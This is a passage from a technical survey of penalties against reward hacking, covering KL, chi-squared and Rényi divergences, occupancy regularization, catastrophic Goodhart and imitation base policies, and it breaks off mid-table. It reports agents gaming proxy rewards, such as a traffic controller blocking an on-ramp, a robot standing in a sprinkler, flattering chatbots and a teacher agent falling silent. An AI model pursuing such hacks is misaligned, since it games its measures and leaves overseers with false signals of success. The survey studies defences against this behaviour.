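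For the same decision, a Gibbs rule with τ = 1 and a base distribution split evenly between the two options takes the gamble 52% of the time. Its choice probabilities depend on the average payoffs, 1 for the gamble and 0.9 for the sure option, but not on the spread of the gamble's payoffs. The multiplier agent accounts for the spread, and it takes the sure option every time because it values each option separately and chooses the best.

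(A coin could help the multiplier agent slightly if its payoffs averaged out within each state of the world, which is the same assumption that makes a quantilizer's randomness useful. The best mixture would take the gamble 2.5% of the time and raise the agent's value from 0.900 to 0.901.)

In 2011 Tomasz Strzalecki identified the axioms behind multiplier preferences. He started from a wider family, variational preferences, in which the agent can penalize beliefs using any convex function. He then added Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same outcomes in some event, those outcomes shouldn't affect the choice between them. With some technical conditions, this leaves only multiplier preferences. Maxmin agents generally violate the principle.

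Multiplier preferences rank options by −θ·log E_q₀[exp(−u/θ)]. This gives the same ranking as the expected value of −exp(−u/θ), which an expected-utility maximizer with belief q₀ and greater risk aversion would use, so multiplier preferences look less like a departure from standard theory. To tell the two agents apart, one must compare how each treats known odds, such as a fair coin, with how it treats its own uncertain beliefs.

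A belief penalty can therefore justify avoiding D when D's true value is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to stay near a base distribution over actions or to choose at random. Designers who cite this literature in support of the Gibbs rule are relying on axioms for a different rule. The worst-case planners of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and of Cohen and Hutter, are closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, since these planners choose the action with the best worst case over a set of beliefs.

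### Learning rewards robustly

Distributionally robust optimization applies the belief penalty to learning from data. The learner assumes its data came from a distribution close to the one it will face, and does as well as possible on the worst distribution within some distance of the data's. If the distance is KL divergence, this is Hansen and Sargent's formula with θ set by the allowed distance.

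Suppose 90% of raters gave D a 7 and 10% gave it −3, for an average of 6, while all raters gave C a 2. A robust learner marks D down because the raters disagree about it. With θ = 1, it values D at −0.70, because the raters who gave it −3 might turn out to be the majority, and the agent takes C. With θ = 5, it values D at 4.5, and the agent takes D.

However, if D fools every rater into giving it a 6, its value stays at 6 for any θ, because a KL penalty can only reweight ratings that somebody gave. This form of robustness handles a change in the mixture of raters or tasks, but not the shared error that a good exploit produces.

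Recent work on language models uses several kinds of set. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies distributional robustness to online training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines distributional robustness with the regret criterion. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Sets based on this distance can include ratings that no rater gave, if they are close enough to those in the data.

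Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set as all possible true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy b, and train the agent for the worst of them. They solve for the worst reward exactly, and the result is again a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Across five simulated environments, their agents had higher worst-case rewards than agents trained with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, which the next section examines. The correlation is undefined in states that the base policy never visits, so the worst reward has no lower limit there.

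Designers could at least measure a correlation by checking true values on a sample of base behaviour. But Liu, Sun and Zheng treat r as a setting that trades robustness against fidelity to the proxy. If designers choose r because they like the resulting agent, the guarantee is no longer based on anything they know about the proxy.

### Almost any penalty protects against something

The equivalence between penalties and uncertainty sets is too general to justify any particular penalty. Suppose designers subtract 10 from the agent's reward whenever it does anything other than B, and as a result it always does B. This policy would also be optimal if they were certain that the proxy overrates A, C and D by 10 and scores B correctly. They could truthfully say that their agent is optimal for an uncertainty set containing only that corrected reward, but nobody has a reason to believe that the set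 contains the true reward.

The theorem of Husain and colleagues covers every concave objective, including both this penalty and the KL penalty. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves something similar about maximum-entropy agents. For any set of rewards, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy does best in the worst case over that set. The proof finds a robust policy π* and uses log π* as the reward. An agent that maximizes this reward plus its entropy will reproduce π*. However, constructing the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first.

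So the designers need to justify the set before they can use it to justify the penalty. For the KL penalty, they would have to explain why the proxy's overestimates have a modest exponential moment under b at the chosen τ. Choosing τ therefore means making a claim about the proxy, which they could test by measuring V for a sample of base actions. They can't simply adjust τ until the agent behaves well.

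The set of possible rewards should also shrink as the designers learn more, but the KL penalty on D stays the same however much evidence they collect. Once they have confirmed D's score of 6, the set should exclude all rewards in which D is worth less, and the agent can guarantee itself 6 by always taking D. The Gibbs rule therefore has the best guarantee only for designers who know a single number, M, about the proxy's errors and nothing about which actions it is likely to have overrated.

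## Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Most of the guarantees so far limit the overestimate c = U − V, which makes sense only if the proxy and the true reward share a unit. Often they don't. For example, a traffic controller might maximize average speed when its designers want short commutes, and minutes can't be subtracted from kilometres per hour. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the two rewards are correlated under the base policy.

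Let u be the proxy reward minus its average under the base policy's occupancy measure, divided by its standard deviation there, and let v be the true reward standardized in the same way. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of u·v over the states and actions that the base policy visits is r, for some r above zero. People tend to choose proxies this way, by picturing typical behaviour and picking a measure that tracks the goal there. The definition also covers learned rewards, since r is at least 1 − ε if a learned reward's mean squared error on base behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. The proxy can still be wrong by any amount about behaviour that is rare enough under the base policy.

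### A lower bound on the true improvement

Write u = r·v + e. Because u·v averages r under the base policy, the remainder e is uncorrelated with v there and has variance 1 − r². For some new policy, let g be the average of u, which is its proxy gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and let G be the average of v, its true gain. Then g = r·G + E[e], where the last term is the average of e under the new policy. Since e averages zero under the base policy, it can inflate g only through the new policy's departure from it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that contribution to √(1 − r²)·√χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

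G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing E[U] − λ·√χ² with λ = σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train on this objective with a method they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that exactly maximizes it can't have a lower true reward than the base policy.

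Liu, Sun and Zheng found the exact worst case, an instance of the duality in the previous section. One can derive it by splitting the true reward instead, as v = r·u + e′. The ratio of the new occupancy to the base occupancy, minus 1, has a mean square of χ², of which g² comes from the part proportional to u. Only the rest of the ratio can interact with e′, which is uncorrelated with u, so

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

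Some true reward with correlation r attains this value, so no better bound exists. With g = 1 and χ² = 2, the exact bound is about 0.46 at r = 0.9 and −0.2 at r = 0.6, compared with 0.43 and −0.22 for the earlier bound. Both bounds cross zero where g² = (1 − r²)·χ². The exact bound therefore guarantees an improvement only when the earlier one does, but it gives the minimum improvement more accurately.

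The table applies the exact bound to the four-action example, with guarantees in standard deviations of V above the base distribution.

| Rule | Proxy gain g | χ² | r needed for a guaranteed gain | Guarantee, r = 0.7 | Guarantee, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty, weight ½ | 0.93 | 0.87 | any above 0 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gibbs rule, τ = 2 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 1.56 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
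| Gibbs rule, τ = 1 | 3.62 | 35 | 0.79 | −0.81 | 1.22 |
| Plain maximization | 5.63 | 99 | 0.82 | −1.92 | 1.49 |

Under the chi-squared rule, p/b is linear in the score, so χ² equals g² and the second term of the bound is zero. Any positive correlation therefore guarantees some gain. At r = 0.9, however, plain maximization has the best guarantee of the five. D is rare, but its high score accounts for almost a third of the proxy's variance under b, so a proxy that was badly wrong about D could not have a correlation of 0.9.

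An agent acting in an environment can't always reach the distribution over states and actions it would like. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward using only familiar states and actions, but the bound is never positive. In their construction for r up to one half, at least three quarters of the proxy's variance comes from the agent's starting state, which no policy can change.

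### Why the penalty applies to occupancy

Language-model developers usually penalize differences in action probabilities, which are easy to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a broad family of divergences, no such penalty can guarantee an improvement, no matter how designers scale it.

Their counterexample has two states in which the proxy reward is the negative of the true reward. The proxy reward is −1 in the first state and 1 in the second, which the agent can never leave. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, r is 0.5, and the base policy moves from the first state to the second with a probability of 1% per step, while a new policy does so with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in the first state is only 0.004, but the second state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from a half to two thirds. The proxy reward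 rises by 0.083 standard deviations and the true reward falls by the same amount.

A KL penalty on actions, weighted by the time the new policy spends in the first state, would rule out that policy only if τ were above 250. The occupancy penalty is about 0.145, which is large enough to rule it out.

The distinction disappears when a language model answers a single prompt, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. It also disappears for the KL divergence if each word counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of words leads to any given text. It matters when a user or a software tool responds in ways the model can't fully predict.

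### Experiments with occupancy penalties

ORPO can't calculate occupancy measures directly, so it trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. It uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty on five tasks with known reward hacks. In the traffic task, a controller rewarded for average speed stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, so that highway traffic keeps flowing while the cars behind it wait. The pandemic controller's proxy omits the political consequences of lockdowns, and the glucose controller's proxy is the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health. The fourth task trains a language model on a small reward model and uses a much larger one's score as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot that waters tomatoes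 can stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The base policy imitates a model of human driving in the traffic task, a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies in the pandemic task, and a standard insulin controller in the glucose task. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty weight, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

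| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |
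| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose and tomato tasks, where the agent's choices affect what it faces later. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result, −10.24.

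With the chi-squared penalty, the language model won 52.8% of comparisons with the base model in the median run, compared with 51.5% with the KL penalty. The more important difference was in the worst of the five runs, where it won 52.0% with chi-squared and 11.9% with KL.

In the pandemic task, staying near the base policy limited how much the agents improved. Even the best penalized agent closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

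These results also depend on using the true reward to choose the penalty weight, which designers can't do if they don't know that reward. The weight has a large effect. In the traffic task, the best weight for the occupancy penalty was 0.2σ, which the formula λ = σ·√(1 − r²) gives for r = 0.98. At a quarter of that weight, the true reward was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

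Liu and colleagues trained agents on their exact worst case, a method they call max-min optimization. They also trained the discriminator for longer, because they found that ORPO's discriminator was too inaccurate to keep the agent away from states the base policy rarely visits. To separate the two changes, they ran ORPO with the longer discriminator training. Their base policies had different true rewards from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable. The worst cases are in standard deviations relative to the base policy.

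| Task | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
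| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training had better worst cases than ORPO but earned less true reward in the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition that motivated ORPO.

All the worst cases in the table are negative, but an agent that solved the max-min problem would have a worst case of zero or better, because the base policy's is exactly zero. By the criterion they were trained on, all these agents are worse than one that imitates the base policy.

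Results at low correlations support the same conclusion. Training with r = 0.1 assumes that the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward, so the agent should stay close to the base policy. But max-min agents trained at that setting scored 0.13 in the tomato task and −169,300 in the glucose task, compared with 5.96 and −79,700 for the base policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but an overcautious agent would match the base policy. More likely, training fails to solve the stated problem, perhaps because the discriminator's estimate of how far the agent has moved from the base policy is inaccurate.

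A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did achieve positive worst-case results, 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the possible rewards were defined over the true reward's features, some of which the proxy omits, such as the political cost of lockdowns.

### Penalizing sharpness instead of distance

A KL penalty slows training, and some developers have stopped using one for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that doesn't refer to a base policy. The penalty is a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, the vector that gives the rate at which expected proxy reward changes with each of the model's parameters. It steers training towards flat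 regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect expected proxy reward.

They argue that hacks tend to be sharp peaks. If similar answers have similar true rewards, a proxy that gives two nearly identical answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. They prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the worse the proxy must be at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. Under further assumptions, a flat maximum makes such pairs rare.

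In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, judged by a larger model that had the correct answers. The true reward collapsed as the gradient grew, and the gradient penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues report that their method also beat a KL penalty on a task with a learned reward, where a GPT model compared the outputs. They also report that, with rule-based rewards, the method stopped the trained model from concentrating on the format of its answers.

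The proofs assume continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose among discrete words. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method avoids regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. This is a serious gap, because a proxy that omits a whole consideration can be wrong without being sharp. For example, a reward for low insulin costs can change smoothly as the doses become dangerously small. The penalty is also zero at any smooth maximum, whether sharp or flat, so it affects which maximum training finds but not how far the agent should optimize. Designers who believe that V changes smoothly have a reason to use the penalty, but they still need a belief about where the proxy is reliable.

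### What designers must know about the base policy

Liu and colleagues suggest that designers who estimate r by checking true rewards on a sample of base behaviour should also calculate a confidence interval. If 50 sampled actions give r = 0.8, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. For a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guarantee is between −0.07 and 0.41, so the designers can't be sure that the policy improves on the base.

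Rare proxy errors make the estimate of the correlation much worse. Suppose that in the four-action example the proxy scores A, B and C correctly, but D is worth 0. The true correlation is 0.77, too low to certify always taking D. A sample of 50 base actions has a 61% chance of containing no D, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1. The penalty vanishes at r = 1, so the agent takes D every time.

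Liu and colleagues had no true rewards to sample in training, so they chose the r with the best worst-case score. A larger r usually allows fewer possible true rewards, so this method can favour a high r just because the worst case is taken over fewer rewards. In the glucose task it selected 0.9, though agents trained at 0.8 had a much better true reward (−33,300, compared with −48,200 at 0.9).

Both bounds exclude policies that visit states the base policy never reaches, where the correlation sets no limit on the true reward, but a trained network can still visit those states. In the traffic task, ORPO's agent spent about 0.04% of its discounted time in states and actions that the discriminator classed as new. Liu and colleagues left these out when they calculated the worst cases. They suspect that the discriminator may have missed such behaviour in the pandemic and glucose tasks, where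 it detected none.

Finally, an agent can improve on a poor base policy and still be poor. The base drivers scored −2,280 in one paper's traffic experiments and −1,004 in the other's, so a controller that scored −1,300 would count as an improvement in the first and as reward hacking in the second. Designers who start from a poor base policy can therefore avoid reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and still end up with an agent that nobody should deploy.

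## When a KL penalty gives no protection: the tails of proxy error

The KL guarantee needs the proxy error to have a finite exponential moment, so large overestimates must become rare very quickly under the base distribution b. If they don't, the guarantee no longer applies, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that an agent can reach any proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from b.

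### A large gain for almost no KL

The tail of a score is the probability that it exceeds x, for large x. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that multiplying it by exp(sx) makes it grow without limit for any s > 0. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A tail of 1/x² is heavy, and a score with that tail exceeds 100 about once in 10,000 draws, while a score with a tail of exp(−x) almost never does.

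Suppose the proxy U exceeds x with probability 1/x² under b, for every x ≥ 1. Its average is 2, and the scores above any threshold t average 2t. Now let the agent raise the probability of exceeding t to 10/t, while keeping relative probabilities the same among scores above t and among scores below it. This adds about (10/t)·2t = 20 to the average score, whatever t is.

| Threshold t | Probability under b | New probability | Added to average U | KL | χ² |
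|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 20 | 0.60 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 20 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |

For large t, the KL divergence is less than (10/t)·log(1/tail(t)). If the tail is heavy, log(1/tail(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL goes to zero. If the tail is exponential, it grows in proportion to t, and the KL approaches a positive number. If U were exponential with the same average of 2, raising that average by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms).

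The same argument works for any number larger than 10, so the penalized objective E_p[U] − τ·KL(p‖b) has no maximum, however large τ is, and the Gibbs rule does not exist.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V has light tails under b, a policy whose KL goes to zero gains no V in the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the overestimate c, some policies therefore have an enormous U but no more V than the base policy, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The designers lose the benefit of training but, because V has light tails, are no worse off than before. If each exploit instead did as much harm as it scored, the agents in the table would lower the average V by about 20.

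The result also applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text, because a KL penalty on each word is equivalent to a KL penalty on the whole text.

The chi-squared divergence doesn't shrink in the table, because it squares the ratio p/b. A quantilizer is even safer here. The 0.2-quantilizer makes a score above 1,000 at most five times as likely, for a probability of at most five in a million. Its average score is 4.5.

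### Light-tailed error

If c is light-tailed and independent of V under b, the KL penalty works well. The Gibbs rule multiplies b by exp(U/τ) = exp(V/τ)·exp(c/τ). Since c and V are independent, the second factor doesn't affect V, so the agent gets the same distribution of V as if it had optimized V directly at the same τ. For example, if V and c are both normal with variance 1, an agent whose policy has a KL divergence of 4 nats from b raises expected U by 4 and expected V by 2. Half the apparent gain is error, but expected V keeps rising as the designers lower τ. Kwa and colleagues state the general result that if V has no upper limit, the expected V of the optimal policy goes to infinity as τ goes to zero.

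That conclusion requires the exponential moment to be finite at every τ, and an error that isn't heavy-tailed under their definition may not meet this condition. Suppose V is standard normal and c is exponential with mean 1. The Gibbs rule then exists only for τ above 1, and its expected V is 1/τ, which stays below 1.

Kwa and colleagues find the same division when the agent draws from b until U exceeds a threshold, which is roughly what a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, expected V falls back to its average under b if c has a regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's. When two such quantities have a very large sum, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary, and here c is the extreme one. If c instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, expected V grows without limit. So with a heavy-tailed c, a quantilizer with a tiny q gains almost nothing over b in expected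 V, though it does no harm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how U and V correlate among the actions with the highest U. The table gives its results for errors independent of V. A power-law tail falls off like 1/x² or another power of 1/x.

| True value V | Overestimate c | Correlation of U and V among the top-scoring actions |
|---|---|---|
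| Uniform | Exponential | Zero past a certain point, where V levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Positive, fading to zero very slowly |
| Uniform | Power law | Negative, with V rising and then falling back to its average under b |
| Power law | Power law, thinner than V's | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law, thicker than V's | Negative |

For power-law errors, they suggest it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of actions, where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this is about half of all actions, and by the same rule, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In one of their examples where V also follows a power law, it puts the limit at one action in 256, but selection becomes counterproductive only at about one in four million.

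Independence matters more than the shape of the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which c averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, yet selecting for U drives expected V to minus infinity. The trick is to give c a thicker tail where V is worse, so the highest scores belong to the worst actions. Kwa and colleagues have a milder example with a light tail. V is normal with variance 1, and c is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Selecting for high U then never takes V beyond 1 on average. (They give the limit as 0, but among the actions with noisy scores, those with V near 1 need the least luck.)

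This kind of dependence is plausible in practice. For example, a chatbot that flatters its raters gets a large positive c because its answers are worse.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, but nobody would use a source of random tokens as b.

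Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored only about two points above an ordinary answer and was extremely unlikely under Llama. An agent that produced it 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a stronger search might find a worse case.

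Light tails in U also suggest, but don't prove, that c has light tails. If these models do have light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain why optimizing learned rewards so often lowers V in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on V, a case the KL penalty has not been shown to handle.

Newer measurements don't change this conclusion much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails for 500 prompts and found them ranging from light to heavy, but their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. They recommend exponential weights, as in the Gibbs rule,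 for light-tailed prompts and weights linear in the score, as with a chi-squared penalty, for heavy-tailed ones. In their tests, choosing between the two for each prompt gave higher true rewards than using either alone. This is evidence that the best penalty varies by prompt, not that reward models have the tails that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

### What training would do, and whether bounds help

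The theorem shows that bad policies with a high penalized score exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed τ, U and the KL would probably grow together, which might also raise V.

They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how severe each hack is. Once most of its reward comes from hacking, it gains a lot from more severe hacks, but it has to reduce KL elsewhere to stay under the cap. It does this by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers, because that loses much less reward than hacking less often would.

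A bounded reward rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, and any reward model with a limited input length has bounded rewards. But the bound has to be tight to help. If the scorer cut off every score at 1,000, the agent in the second row of the first table would still gain about 10 for a KL of 0.08. Clipping can also introduce an error. The designers of a stock-trading agent care about rare huge gains and losses, but clipped rewards give the agent no reason to take them into account.

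### Penalties that react to rare high ratios

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(p‖b) = log E_p[(p/b)^(α−1)] / (α − 1),

which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. They prove that a limit on D_α limits the rise in expected U even for some heavy tails, namely those that shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. A power law is heavier than that. For the 1/x² tail, though, an order above 2 is enough, by Hölder's inequality. At order 3, the divergence for the agents in the first table rises from 6.9 at t = 1,000 to 10.4 at t = 1,000,000, so distant exploits become more expensive instead of cheaper.

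These bounds limit how far the proxy can inflate, and they don't show that V rises.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on a proxy whose scores they had raised to a power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. This makes the tail heavy without changing how the proxy ranks any two answers. With a KL penalty, the proxy score kept climbing while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. They used the same penalty weight τ for every order, but D_α never decreases as α rises, so the Rényi agents also faced a stronger penalty. A KL agent with a larger τ would have been a fairer comparison.

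In a second experiment, closer to a real exploit, an agent fed tokens directly to a reward model, an attack that can find meaningless sequences with very high scores. Under the KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail during training, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. So designers may find a light tail when they measure it on ordinary texts, and still train an agent that produces sequences from a region where the tail is heavy.

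### Low training error and high regret

Designers usually check a learned reward by its average error on its training data. Fluri and colleagues have shown that low error on this data does not guarantee low regret, even when a penalty keeps the agent near the base policy.

The four-action example shows how this can happen without heavy tails. If D is again worth 0 and the other scores are correct, the average error under b is only 0.06, but the Gibbs rule at τ = 1 averages a V of 0.54, which is less than b achieves. If D is instead ten thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million, and its score rises from 6 to 15.2, the average error drops to 0.000015. The product b·exp(U) for D is almost unchanged, so the Gibbs rule behaves much as before and V is about as low.

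Recent work describes this as a mismatch between two distributions. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that designers fit the reward model to data from the base policy, but the KL-penalized agent depends on the model's accuracy where exp(U/τ) is large. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting gap using the training error and an amplification factor for how far the agent has moved from the training data. In the second version of the example, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by about 600. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a partly spurious reward looks predictive in training but optimizing it lowers the true acceptance rate.

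One remedy is to keep refitting the reward model, giving more weight to the training examples that the current agent is more likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help with a one-in-a-million action like D, because the data will almost certainly contain no examples of it.

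Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for KL-penalized agents, but it assumes light-tailed noise and a bound on the reward model's error at each point, not just on average. It lists heavy tails as an open problem.

### Staying close to an imitation

So far we have assumed that the designers trust b. For a language model, b is a trained imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to the imitation without being close to people. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator, which is uncertain about this, gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that matches the imitator, and so presses the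 button 0.5% of the time, has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from people. An agent that always presses it has a KL of 5.3 nats from the imitator.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the people it imitates and favours those with short programs. For any event E that has never happened, each model has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until E happens and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward. As with the doomsday models in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the data so far cannot distinguish the two, so the variant's probability relative to the original model depends only on the length of the extra code. If the extra code takes 30 bits, say, an agent that waits for E and then pursues reward without restraint has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats over its whole life.

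A doomsday model made Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious, but a model in which people abandon their usual behaviour after E lets this agent abandon it too.

More training data barely helps. As simple events occur in the data, E has to become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Bounding the reward doesn't help either, since the theorem already assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1.

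An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

Agents learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. They used most of the KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the real conversations in its training data had a teacher who kept ignoring the student. GPT-3.5 rated the agent's conversations better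 than the base model's 15% of the time for the smaller budget and 11% for the larger.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent although the KL per token was lower, so developers who track KL per token would miss the change.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior while incurring little KL penalty. It doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, or whether a real model would respond to an unprecedented event like the ideal imitator, which is uncomputable.

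Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the new base never gives an action more probability than the people do. An agent within a given KL of the new base is then within the same KL of the people, and it never takes an action that they would never take.

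Nobody knows how to compute such a base policy at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may leave out the model that matters.

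## Stopping the optimization early

Early stopping limits optimization without a penalty term, but designers have to choose when to stop. The best time is the turning point of the Goodhart effect, after which V falls. Designers can't observe V directly, so they need either a theory that predicts the turning point or a way to detect it.

### How the training path bends

Karwowski and colleagues explain the Goodhart effect by the shape that the occupancy measures of all policies form. An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, so every policy corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. These points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides like a cube or a pyramid, whose corners are policies that never randomize. A reward is also a list with one number per combination, and a policy earns the sum of the products of matching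 entries in the two lists. A reward therefore gives a direction in this space, and the policies furthest in that direction earn the most.

The angle between U and V measures how much the two rewards disagree. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues remove the part of each reward that gives every policy the same total. The angle is then zero exactly when U and V rank all policies alike.

Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises U fastest. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along U, and V rises too if the angle between U and V is below 90°. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to continue along that side, which may lower V. It bends again at each further side. The gain in U per unit of distance never increases from stretch to stretch, so later stretches run closer to a right angle with U, and V is more likely to fall.

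In the four-action example, the policies form a tetrahedron with corners A, B, C and D. Suppose D is really worth 1.5 and the other scores are correct.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | D | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
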